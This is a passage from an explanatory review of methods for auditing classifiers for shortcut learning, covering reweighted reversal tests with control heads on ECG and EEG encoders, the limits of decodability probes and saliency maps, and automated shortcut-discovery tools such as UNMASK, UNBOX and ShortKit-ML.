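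A model that uses only the device, and gives everyone on device A a higher score, has an AUROC of 0.80 on the original records. Its AUROC falls to 0.50 when the records are weighted to make device and diagnosis independent, and to 0.20 with the reversed weights. A model's AUROC is the same in all three cases if, among patients with the same diagnosis, its scores have the same distribution on both devices.

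The test loses precision because the 20 rare records carry 80% of the weight. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.25^2 + 20 \times 4^2} \approx 31$$

The result is about as uncertain as one from 31 equally weighted records. This effective sample size shrinks quickly as the association gets stronger. If the devices had split the patients 49 to 1 instead of 40 to 10, it would be about 2.

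If device B had recorded no sick patients, the test would be impossible. The weight for that cell of the table would be 40/0, and no weighting of the other records can show how the model scores a sick patient on device B. The COVID-19 detectors described earlier had this problem because each diagnosis came from a single source, so two of the four cells were empty.

### Why the test needs a control

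Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of this test in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, selecting records instead of weighting them. Their network, trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays from Mount Sinai, had an AUROC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. They then built smaller test sets that paired each fracture image with an image of a similar patient without a fracture. This removed the associations between the matched variables and fracture but did not reverse them.

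| What the paired patients had in common | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random pairs) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also hospital variables, such as the scanner | 0.52 |

Once none of these variables could help, the network did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the predictions of a hip fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia, with fewer variables available for matching. The detector's AUROC stayed at 0.99. The test requires only a model's predictions, the diagnoses and some facts about the patients, so auditors can use it on a finished model.

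But a drop doesn't prove reliance. Suppose device A is in an emergency department, where even people without heart disease are often acutely unwell and have unusual ECGs. The reversed weights count each of those people four times, so even a model that ignores the device might make more errors. To allow for this, the auditor needs a control: a comparable model trained without the association and tested on the same reweighted records.

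### How PhysioTRACE works

Mussabayeva and colleagues included such a control in PhysioTRACE, an audit published in September 2026 for a frozen encoder with a small diagnostic head. The auditor fits two linear heads to the same training embeddings, the lists of numbers that the encoder produces. The exposed head learns from records in which device and diagnosis go together. The control head learns from the same records, weighted to make device and diagnosis independent. In the example above, the weights would be 0.625 for common records and 2.5 for rare ones. The auditor then freezes both heads. The audit has four steps: Recover, Stress, Intervene and Verify.

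Recover measures how well a probe can read the device from the embedding. The result never affects the verdict.

Stress is the reversal test. A test record with diagnosis y and device u gets the weight

$$\omega_i^{(e)} \propto \frac{\pi_e(y_i, u_i)}{\hat p(y_i, u_i)}$$

where the denominator is the share of test records with that combination and the numerator is the share the auditor wants in condition e. The aligned condition keeps the association the exposed head learned from, the independent condition removes it, and the reversed condition inverts it. For each head f, let D(f) be its AUROC in the aligned condition minus its AUROC in the reversed condition. The excess vulnerability is

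$$G = D(f_{\text{exposed}}) - D(f_{\text{control}})$$

Intervene removes the part of the embedding that carries the device and leaves both heads as they are:

$$T_U(h) = h - W^{\dagger} U U^{\top} W (h - \mu)$$

Here h is the embedding and μ is an average from the training data. The matrix W rescales the embedding so that it varies equally in every direction, U contains the direction or directions to remove, and W† converts the result back to the original scale.

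For example, an input might have the embedding (2, 1) in a model whose embeddings need no rescaling and average zero across inputs. If the device direction is (0.6, 0.8), the embedding's component along it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the embedding leaves (0.8, −0.6). The output of a head with weights (1, 0) falls from 2 to 0.8 because it relied partly on the device direction. The output of a head with weights (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1 because it never used that direction.

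The auditor finds the direction using only training data. If each recording exists in several versions that differ only in how they were made, the average difference between two versions gives the direction. Otherwise, the auditor subtracts the average embedding of sick patients from each sick patient's embedding, and the average embedding of healthy patients from each healthy patient's, then fits a probe to predict the device. Without that subtraction, the probe would partly pick up the diagnosis, since a larger share of one device's patients are sick.

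Verify checks whether the removal is a good remedy. It must reduce G by more than removing random directions does, which rules out the possibility that any removal would have helped. It must also cost little ordinary performance. The auditor sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and compares it with the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. The audit can then give one of three verdicts:

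- No reliance: G is below a minimum size set in advance, or its 95% interval includes zero.
- Reliance, remedy certified: G is large enough, and the removal passes both checks.
- Reliance, remedy refused: G is large enough, but the removal fails at least one check.

The rule detects reliance in only one direction. If a head had learned to use the device the opposite way round, it would do better after the reversal, so G would be negative and the verdict would be "no reliance". *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the reversal is complete and a score containing only the unwanted feature, with its sign flipped, ranks every case correctly. A high AUROC in the reversed condition therefore isn't enough to rule out reliance, and an auditor should look at the AUROC in all three conditions.

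### A planted shortcut in brain recordings

Mussabayeva and colleagues first tried the audit on a shortcut they had created. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp relative to a reference, and software can recompute the recording with a different reference. They made three versions of each recording in a public dataset, each with a different reference, which left the patient's brain activity and diagnosis unchanged. They then fitted exposed heads to training data in which one of the references was associated with abnormal recordings. The encoders were small networks trained either to diagnose only or to both diagnose and reconstruct the signal. The table shows the second group's average AUROC on 185 held-out recordings.

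| Head | Aligned | Independent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 |
| Exposed, random directions removed | 0.832 | 0.728 | 0.609 |
| Exposed, reference directions removed | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 |

The exposed head lost 0.22 and the control lost nothing, so G was 0.22. For the encoders trained only to diagnose, G was 0.20. Three references can differ in at most two directions, and removing two directions brought G to almost zero in both cases.

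For example, for one patient's normal recording, an exposed head gave a 76% probability of abnormality with the reference it had learned to associate with illness, and 14% and 19% with the other two references. The control gave between 32% and 36% for all three. After the removal, the exposed head gave between 32% and 42%, so it classified all three versions as normal.

Ordinary tests would have missed this. Mussabayeva and colleagues also trained separate heads on recordings with a single reference, then tested each head on recordings with that reference and with the others. Removing the two directions changed the average AUROC of these tests by less than 0.002. The directions were therefore useless for ordinary diagnosis, and only a head that had learned from the association performed worse when the association was reversed.

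This experiment shows that the audit can find a strong, cleanly separated shortcut. The audit is harder with real devices, because different patients go to different devices and nobody can recompute an ECG as if another machine had recorded it.

### Real ECG devices

The main test on real devices used 8,888 ECGs from 7,237 patients in PTB-XL, a public collection, all recorded on the two most common devices at one site. Of the ECGs from one device, 82% were normal, compared with 29% from the other. Mussabayeva and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, with at least 83 test ECGs in every cell. In the worst group, the effective sample size after the reversal was 756. They required G to be at least 0.01 and allowed the remedy to reduce AUROC by at most 0.01.

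They audited two public encoders, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, with their own heads:

| Encoder and head | Aligned | Independent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder, exposed | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| ECGFounder, control | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.895 |
| ECGFounder, exposed, direction removed | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| ECGFounder, control, direction removed | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| CLEF-Small, exposed | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.790 |
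| CLEF-Small, control | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.831 |
| CLEF-Small, exposed, direction removed | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.847 |
| CLEF-Small, control, direction removed | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.847 |

With ECGFounder, the exposed head lost 0.065 when the association reversed, and the control head lost 0.041. The excess vulnerability was 0.023, so an auditor without a control would have overstated it almost threefold. Removing one direction reduced G by 91%, more than removing any of 100 random directions did. The control head lost 0.004 in the independent condition after the removal, and the remedy was certified.

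With CLEF-Small, G was 0.060. Removing one direction reduced it by 63%, and again no random direction reduced it as much. But the removal also lowered AUROC by 0.039, almost four times the limit, so the remedy failed the audit. After the removal, both heads also did better in the reversed condition than in the aligned one. The direction evidently carried information about the disease as well as the device.

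Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, found a larger effect of this kind in a model that outlines structures in brain scans. Removing the directions that identified the scanning site, at all five stages of the encoder, cut the overlap with the reference outlines from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.83. A larger drop than random removal causes shows that the chosen directions matter to the model, but they may matter because they carry information about anatomy, so the audit needs a separate limit on lost performance.

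Mussabayeva and colleagues also audited ECGFounder on two devices at another site, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated. The odds ratio was 1.04, compared with 11 to 12 for the main pair (1 means no association). They still tested the heads with a reversal as strong as the one for the main pair. Such strong reweighting might have produced a positive G by itself, but G was only 0.00007, and the verdict was no reliance.

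### Why decodability is not enough

A probe for the device is much easier to run than this audit, and researchers often treat its accuracy as a sign of risk. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain that this can mislead because two tasks can use exactly the same features with different weights. In the two-number example above, a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) detects the device, while a head with weights (0.8, −0.6) uses the same two numbers but gives an output that does not depend on the device. A new final layer may therefore predict race or the scanner from a disease model's features even if the original layer does not use that information.

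Probes also often score high. Rahbar used a probe to predict the scanning site from a pretrained brain-scan model, and it scored 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.96 on an untrained copy of the model with random parameters, and 0.95 on the raw scan itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points. So the probe's success came from the scans and didn't show what the model had learned.

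Mussabayeva and colleagues compared decodability with performance under changed conditions across several encoders. The direction of the relation depended on the dataset, which suggests that decodability is not a reliable warning that a model will do worse when conditions change. They measured decodability in bits, as the improvement in predicting a recording's source over knowing only how common each source is. The table shows some of the encoders.

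| Data and encoder | Decodability (bits) | AUROC on data from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, trained only on the task | 0.48 | 0.816 |
| EEG, trained to fill in masked signal | 0.92 | 0.628 |
| EEG, CBraMod | 0.97 | 0.547 |
| ECG, trained to fill in masked signal | 0.01 | 0.706 |
| ECG, ECGFounder | 0.28 | 0.859 |
| ECG, MERL | 0.34 | 0.874 |

The encoders with the most decodable source did worst on other sources in the EEG data, but in the ECG data the encoder with the least decodable source did worst. Both comparisons were small, with eight encoders for EEG and seven for ECG, and the EEG test data came from only four people. Performance can also fall for reasons other than reliance on the source. The two ECG encoders in the device audit give more direct evidence, since the device was less decodable from CLEF-Small but its G was larger.

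Klein also found no stable relation between accuracy and sensitivity to an unwanted feature when testing probes on language models. Researchers use probes to measure a concept, such as a person's occupation, from a model's internal numbers. Klein trained many probes to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, using data in which gender matched occupation 90% of the time. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, 65 probes were statistically as accurate as the best one. Changing only the gender in a biography moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on the probe. Across four such tasks, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and its sensitivity to the unwanted feature ranged from −0.61 to +0.38.

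The association in the training data mattered more. In ordinary product reviews, writing in the first person is unrelated to whether the review is negative. When Klein selected training reviews so that the two were correlated, the probes began to respond to words like "I" and "my". Without this correlation in the training data, the systematic effect mostly disappeared.

Chest X-ray models show a similar pattern. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed one patient characteristic at a time from the embeddings of six models and measured how much worse a classifier then detected ten findings. A probe could predict sex from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.94, but removing sex lowered the AUROC for detecting findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.77, but removing it lowered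 detection by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 characteristics. The strength of a characteristic's association with a finding explained about half of the variation in these drops. However, Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so they measured how well a classifier could do without the information. An existing classifier might have relied on it more. Heart failure also isn't a spurious feature, since it causes some of the findings, such as fluid in the lungs.

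Pathology provides the best evidence on the other side. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a measure taken from the embeddings alone closely tracked the amount of shortcut learning in later tasks. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested six pathology encoders by fitting heads to slides with increasingly strong associations between hospital and diagnosis, then testing every head on slides without the association. Accuracy generally fell as the training association grew. CONCH, one of the two encoders that encoded the hospital least, had the best average score, but KEEP, the other, had the lowest score on one breast cancer dataset with one type of head.

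These results are compatible with the others. One of Carretero and colleagues' measures compares how strongly slides group by hospital with how strongly they group by biology, which is more informative than whether a probe can identify the hospital. Such a measure may help in choosing an encoder, but heads on the same encoder can differ in whether they use the hospital.

Choosing what to remove requires the same caution. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. The features that best matched the probe's weights were not necessarily the ones the model used. To identify the features the model used, the researchers had to switch features off and compare the effect with that of switching off random ones.

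### Auditing a vendor's classifier

PhysioTRACE suits a hospital that fits its own head to a public encoder. A vendor's classifier comes with a head already fitted, and the hospital usually can't see how the vendor fitted it. If the vendor gives access to the embeddings, the hospital can fit a control head to them. But the two heads may differ for other reasons, such as the vendor's training data or settings, and G would include those differences. If the vendor provides only predictions, the hospital would have to train a whole comparable model as a control.

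Without a control, the hospital can reweight its own records and measure the classifier's total loss, much as Badgeley and colleagues did by matching. A large loss is a reason to investigate further, but the ECGFounder control shows how much of it may be unrelated to the association in training. A small loss is somewhat reassuring if the effective sample is large, but it doesn't rule out reliance on the shortcut, because the patients with high weights might be easier to diagnose, which would hide some of that reliance.

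Every version of the test also assumes that the patients in each cell resemble those the model will be used on elsewhere. In the example with 100 records, the reversed result depends mostly on 10 healthy patients from device A and 10 sick patients from device B. If the hospital had a special reason to send them to the less usual device, they may differ from patients at a hospital where that choice is routine.

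### What "device" stands for

In the EEG experiment, the versions of a recording differed only in the reference. In the ECG data, the two devices also differed in when the hospital used them, for which patients and in what routine. Mussabayeva and colleagues checked how much this mattered by fitting heads on only a patient's age, sex and year of recording. These heads had a G of 0.061, higher than ECGFounder's 0.023 and about the same as CLEF-Small's 0.060. The results therefore reflect all the differences associated with the device, and the hardware itself may contribute little.

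Narrower samples gave smaller effects. Among ECGs from 1990 to 1999, when the hospital used both devices, G was 0.014 for ECGFounder and 0.050 for CLEF-Small. Among the 3,147 ECGs whose diagnosis a person had checked, G was 0.002 and 0.006, respectively. Both are below the 0.01 the audit required, so the same rule would have returned "no reliance" for both encoders. The smallest cell in that subset had only seven ECGs, and Mussabayeva and colleagues treat the result only as a check on the main analysis. Still, it remains unclear how much of the measured reliance depends on how the dataset's diagnoses were made.

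*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines reliance more narrowly, as only the effect of changing the property itself. Switching the reference of an EEG recording does this, but reweighting ECGs doesn't, since every patient keeps the device they had. The audit therefore doesn't show how the model would respond if a hospital replaced an old ECG machine but kept the same patients and routine. To find out, the hospital could record some patients on both machines.

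## Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

Most audit methods require the auditor to already suspect a particular shortcut. Mussabayeva and colleagues could test ECG models for reliance on the recording device because they suspected it and knew which device had made each recording. With a table of patient records, an auditor can shuffle every column in turn without suspecting any particular one, but an X-ray has no columns to shuffle. An auditor who thinks of the metal token in the corner of an image can cover it and run the model again, but discovering that the corner matters is much harder if nobody has thought of it.

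### Saliency maps and concepts

Auditors often look for unknown shortcuts with a saliency map, a heat map that marks the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. The simplest kind colours each pixel by the size of a gradient:

$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A gradient saliency map shows how fast the model's score for a given class changes when each pixel changes slightly. If a corner containing a token is bright on the map, the model may be using the token as a shortcut.

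Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used three tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising dog breeds. In each task, they planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

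They then checked that the models had really learned the shortcut, using what they call the spurious score:

$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x + c) = j \,\mid\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here f(x) is the class the model predicts for an unmarked image x, x + c is the same image with the mark added, and j is the class that the mark accompanied in training. A score of 0.9 means adding the tag turns 90% of the model's other predictions into "pre-puberty". Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three marks. The score tests reliance directly, but it can only be computed if the mark is known.

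Adebayo and colleagues judged the saliency maps by measuring how similar pairs of maps looked, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak similarity. The table shows the results for the tag in hand X-rays, using the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network.

| Measure | Maps compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
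|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model on tagged images, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model against normal model, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Normal model against spurious model, on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | Normal model on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |

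If the auditor knows about the tag and runs the model on a tagged image, the maps highlight the tag, but they also highlight it when the model ignores it. The normal model's gradient map resembled the ideal map almost as closely as the spurious model's did (0.56 against 0.65), so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the model relies on it.

On untagged images, the gradient maps of the two models were only weakly similar, so learning the shortcut did change the maps. But an auditor has only one model and can't see how its maps would have looked without the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that an auditor can't use the maps to find a tag or stripe they don't already know about. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the auditor knew what to look for.

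Another method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures a model's reliance on concepts instead of pixels. The auditor collects images that show a concept and fits a linear classifier that separates them from other images by the model's internal activations. The auditor then measures how the score for a class changes when the activations move in the direction of the concept. Testing the concept "hospital tag" exposed the models that relied on the tag. The method also worked for the stripes, but not reliably for the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. However, the auditor has to think of testing the tag. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only the bones and joints that a radiologist would examine, they could not tell spurious models from normal ones by their scores.

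They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier using these tools. Some participants saw a saliency map (from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), some saw TCAV scores, and some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. In half the conditions, participants were warned about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

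| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered participants' rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The influential training images lowered the rating of the normal model just as much, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model.

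These results cover image models and the explanation tools of 2022. In more recent methods, a program rather than a person looks for possible shortcuts. It either proposes many candidates and tests each one on the model, or searches for inputs that the model responds to strongly.

### Proposing and testing patterns in text

UNMASK, published in August 2026, does this for models that classify text. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tried it mainly on a task called natural language inference. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the examples in the standard training set, MNLI, often produced a contradiction by adding a word like "not". A model can therefore do well by looking for negation without comparing the sentences. UNMASK searches for such patterns in five steps:

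1. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never". This produced 625 candidates.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. Removing faulty rules and near-duplicates left 172.
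3. A statistical test checks whether a label is more common where a rule applies, with a correction for the number of rules tested. A rule must pass again on examples held back for the purpose. UNMASK keeps the ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.
4. UNMASK runs the audited model on examples where the pattern is present but the usual label is wrong. A model that relies on the pattern should still predict that label unusually often.
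5. GPT-4o edits examples as little as possible so that the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same. The rule itself checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two language models that Ravuru and Srivastava had trained on the same data. The table shows five of the patterns. An odds ratio of 2.86 means the odds of the label are 2.86 times as high when the pattern is present.

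| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability after the edit, in points | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
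| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The difference between the two models shows why a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. BERT and RoBERTa had the same opportunity to learn all ten patterns, but the edits showed no sign that RoBERTa relied on three that BERT used. A model that has learned to compare the sentences properly may gain little from a pattern that hints at the same answer. Step 4 alone would have missed this difference, because all ten patterns passed it for both models. Examples that contain a pattern can differ from other examples in many ways, and any of those differences could mislead the model.

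Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01 as evidence that strong correlations can go unused. But BERT may well use this pattern too. The average change for BERT was −7.4 points, about the same as the −7.9 points for negation, which had 421 examples and passed the test easily. This pattern is rare, and its test had only 27 edited examples. They calculated that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

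The results for film reviews are clearer. In two collections of reviews, UNMASK found words such as "excellent" and "stupid" that strongly predicted whether a review was positive, with average odds ratios of about 5. Five patterns in one collection and eight in the other occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none passed. The average change in probability was less than one percentage point. BERT therefore doesn't depend on those particular words, but it may still respond to praise, because the edits had to preserve each review's verdict and so probably replaced "excellent" with other words of praise.

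A person still has to decide which confirmed patterns are shortcuts, because some may be legitimate. In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, UNMASK confirmed all ten of its patterns. Six involved words for religious, racial or sexual identity, which a fair model should not treat as toxic in themselves. Another was the presence of insults like "idiot", which many people would consider a good reason to call a comment toxic.

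A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. However, removing one pattern can change other things in the sentence, and UNMASK removes patterns that occur together all at once, so the measured change can overstate the effect of any one pattern. UNMASK also can't find a shortcut that nobody could write as a simple rule, such as a writing style or a topic.

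UNMASK changes the model's input and needs only its output probabilities, so it could test a vendor's classifier. But its search for candidate shortcuts needs labelled training examples. A customer without the vendor's training data could search its own labelled texts, though this would find the patterns that predict the label in those texts, and the vendor's model may have learned different patterns.

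### Locating and naming cues in images

Images are harder because a program can't easily write a rule for "blurred background" or remove the blur without changing something else. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) narrows the problem to finding where in the image a shortcut lies. Its method starts with a named attribute, such as the patient's sex, and looks for the parts of each image through which that attribute might affect the prediction.

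It uses two extra models for comparison. One learns the same task as the audited model, but from training data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are nearly unrelated. The other learns to predict the attribute. For each image, the auditor makes a saliency map from all three models, divides each map into a grid and ranks the cells by importance. Let u, v and w be the ranks from the audited model, the attribute model and the comparison model. The shortcut score is the correlation that remains between u and v after accounting for w:

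$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \text{corr}\big(u - \hat u(w),\; v - \hat v(w)\big)$$

The terms with hats are the ranks that a linear regression predicts from w. A high score means that the audited model and the attribute model emphasise the same places more than the task would explain. Because a correlation is an average over the cells, the auditor can also map the possible shortcut by showing how much each cell contributes. Swapping v and w gives a second map, of the places that matter for the task.

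The last step sorts the images into groups with similar maps, eight by default, because a single average over all images could hide a cue that appears only in some of them. The audited model had learned to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, using data in which 90% of the positive cases were women and 90% of the negative cases were men. The task maps highlighted the lungs, while the shortcut maps highlighted the shadow of the breasts and areas below the lungs.

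Achara and colleagues tested the maps on five image collections, with two types of neural network for each. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of four subgroups, such as women with fluid and men without it. Masking an eighth of the image in places that mattered for the task usually reduced accuracy sharply. Masking an equal area in places that the shortcut maps highlighted changed accuracy much less, but it narrowed the gap in only three of the ten cases. If those places carried the whole shortcut, masking them should have narrowed the gap more often.

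A second test weakened the model's internal activations at shortcut locations and strengthened those at task locations during a run, without changing the model's parameters. This narrowed the average gap in all ten cases, although in one by only 0.1 percentage points. For one of the CheXpert models, the gap shrank from 37 to 24 points and accuracy rose by 3 points. The strengthening probably contributed to these results. For tissue slides from different hospitals and skin images from different sources, weakening the shortcut locations alone did not reliably help, perhaps because differences in staining or colour affect the entire image.

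The method needs a suspected shortcut and enough labelled data to train two further models. If an auditor suspects a sex-related shortcut, it can show what the model may be looking at, but it can't find shortcuts that nobody suspects. Achara and colleagues suggest first using other programs to search for groups of images with unusually many errors, and then testing what those images have in common.

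Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, work with much less. Their method needs no training data, activations or labels, only the probabilities that an image classifier returns. It searches for a description of the images that a class responds to:

1. Start with a simple description, such as "a picture of a bird".
2. Have an image generator draw it.
3. Show the picture to the classifier and record the probability of the chosen class.
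4. Tell a language model in words whether the probability rose or fell and how far it still has to go.
5. Have the language model suggest changes, rewrite the description and repeat.

The search stops when the classifier has chosen the class ten times in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. On two high-end graphics processors, a round takes about 15 seconds, so one class can take up to four hours. During the search, UNBOX also tests each important word from successful descriptions by itself and keeps the five with the highest scores.

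Audits can find possible shortcuts that nobody named in advance. For the class "snorkel", the standard classifier ResNet-50 responded to water, waves and sea animals, often more than to the snorkel itself. Another classifier gave high scores for "space bar" to scenes of people typing, whether or not the key was visible.

The main numerical test used Waterbirds, a collection of images in which birds are pasted onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. UNBOX used a vision-language model to describe every high-scoring generated picture, then counted the words in the descriptions. "Water" was prominent for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used such words to sort the training images into groups, then trained a new classifier to do well on the group with the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%,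 compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with the true group labels. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the figures were 90.0%, 47.7% and 90.0%, in the same order.

So the words were good enough to separate the groups. But this test measures a new classifier, trained on the images UNBOX is supposed to do without, rather than how much the original classifier relied on water. A word may also be common for a reason unrelated to the classifier, such as an image generator's tendency to draw birds on branches. To follow up, the auditor could make pairs of pictures that differ only in the background and compare the original classifier's predictions.

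UNBOX intervenes on the input by creating new pictures, but it changes many things at once and never alters the model. It also has trouble with cues that are hard to put into words. In the ImageNet photo collection, pictures of howler monkeys often have dense leaves in the background, and the search failed to settle on a description for that class. A slight blur or a scanner's grain would probably be at least as hard to find.

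### Searching inside the model

An auditor with access to the model's embeddings, the numbers it computes to represent each input, can search those instead. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 tests in one software package and evaluates 13 that need only embeddings. Some check whether a probe can predict an attribute such as sex from the embedding. Others check whether the embeddings form clusters that match the attribute, whether individual embedding values differ between groups, or whether a classifier fitted to the embeddings makes more errors for one group. The package then counts how many tests flag a possible shortcut.

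Combining tests makes sense because each can miss a signal that another detects. Cajas and colleagues examined this with artificial embeddings in which they shifted a few of the numbers for one group. The table shows how many of 12 tests raised an alarm, with the shift measured in standard deviations. (One of the 13 tests needs two attributes, so they left it out.)

| Planted shift | Tests that raised an alarm |
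|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 of 12 |
| 0.5 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| 0.8 or more | 8 of 12 |

Three of the 12 tests always raised an alarm, even without any shift, and four never did. Only the other five carried information, so the rule that Cajas and colleagues recommend, at least seven alarms, amounts to requiring at least four from those five. The rule produced no false positives in the artificial data without a shift, but it missed the planted shift of 0.2.

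In embeddings of CheXpert images from seven models, six to eight of the 13 tests detected information about the patient's sex. Excluding the three tests that always raise an alarm, three to five of the remaining ten did. These results are evidence of what the embeddings contain, but Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that the models rely on it, for the same reasons that apply to decodability in general. The tests they evaluated observe the embeddings and don't intervene on the model. The tests also need labels for each attribute, so the package can screen a long list of suspected shortcuts but can't find shortcuts that nobody has listed.

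*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, October 2026) went further inside a model and did intervene on its parts. The model divides each image into 196 patches and combines information from them in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, components that give some patches more weight than others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for heads with unusually concentrated attention and found one that put 35% of its attention on a single patch of a chest X-ray, which contained a text annotation in the top left corner. No other head put more than about 12% on one patch. In 62% of 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, the head gave that corner more than twice as much attention as the centre of the image.

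To test whether the head was attending to the text, Muhumuza and Kalenzi replaced the corner with a realistic continuation of the surrounding tissue. Attention to the lungs rose by half on average in the affected images and didn't change in the others. This is good evidence that something in the annotated corner draws the head's attention. It also shows how a search for unusual components can find a possible shortcut that nobody had named beforehand.

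But a model can attend to an annotation without relying on it for the diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in a version of the model trained to diagnose X-rays and counted how many diagnoses changed. They did the same with this head and two others with focused attention.

| Heads switched off | Affected images | Other images | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corner head | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
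| The corner head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

If the diagnoses depended on annotations through these heads, switching the heads off should have had a larger effect on images where the corner head attended to an annotation. It didn't, and a second diagnostic model gave the same result. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other components carry the same information, so the shortcut still works when a few are switched off. That is possible, but the results would look the same if the diagnostic models didn't rely on the annotations at all.

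They first found the head in a model trained only on everyday photographs, which makes the second explanation more plausible, because those photographs couldn't have taught the model any link between X-ray annotations and disease. The head responded to strong local contrast, which is common in printed text. A more direct test would be to run the diagnostic models on the X-rays with the corner filled in and see whether the diagnosis changes. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar by swapping the laterality markers between images.

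### Comparing a language model before and after a change

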